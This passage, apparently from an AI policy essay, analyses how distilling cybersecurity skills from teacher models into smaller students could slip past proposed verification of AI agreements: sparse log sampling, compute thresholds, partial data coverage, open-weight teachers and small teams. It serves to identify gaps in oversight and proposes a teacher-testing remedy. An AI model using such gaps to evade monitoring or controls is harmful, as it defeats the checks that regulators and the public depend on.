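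Sampling works much better for large campaigns than for narrow projects. If a company keeps a fraction p of its records, a project that makes n requests will leave an average of np in the sample, and the chance that it leaves none is about e^(−np). If the company keeps one record in 100,000, a campaign of Alibaba's size would leave about 1,500 exchanges in the sample, CTF-Dojo at most three, and SWE-Gym about one, with a 32% chance of none. An inspector could learn almost nothing from three exchanges about security puzzles.

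Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to uses of thousands of high-end chips over several months, partly because small violations are hard to tell from statistical noise. Based on MIRI's figure for the Nvidia H100, 2,000 chips would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in two months. CTF-Dojo's teachers used at most 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of that total, and Alibaba's campaign used at most about a third of it.

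A large training run can also contain a small amount of data that the checks do not cover. Baker and colleagues say their methods could verify a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would make up 1.5% of a ten-trillion-token training set. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge, in discussing limits on military models, that "small-scale AI may often suffice for narrow applications".

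They think leaving small uses alone limits government overreach, since checking them would mean intruding on small computing clusters and even consumer hardware. Two of their methods might still cover small uses of a frontier model. Security features built into the chips, or devices that record the data passing between chips, could help confirm that the model's parameters stay encrypted and that inspectors know of every use. Neither method is ready, because current chip security is probably breakable and the strongest recording devices would require new hardware.

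### An open-weight teacher on the developer's own machines

Encrypting a model's parameters does not protect them once its owner has published them. The teacher models in Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo were open-weight, so no provider could examine requests or withhold answers. Both projects used too little computing for the proposed inspections. A small group is also less likely to include a whistleblower. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, any of whom might report a violation, while five researchers produced both Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo.

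Testing the student would still work if its developer released it or had to submit it for testing. Otherwise, the last chance to intervene was when the teacher was released. The teacher's abilities are a rough guide to the danger, since most students in the experiments performed worse than their teachers, though Cyber-Zero's largest student outperformed its teacher.

A company that plans to publish a model could test it as a teacher as well as on its own. It could have the model generate successful runs in a dangerous subject, train several smaller open-weight models on them, and measure how much each one improved. CTF-Dojo did nearly the same thing with about 7,900 attempts, so the cost would be small for a company able to train the teacher. This test would complement OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss-120b, which used that model as the student.
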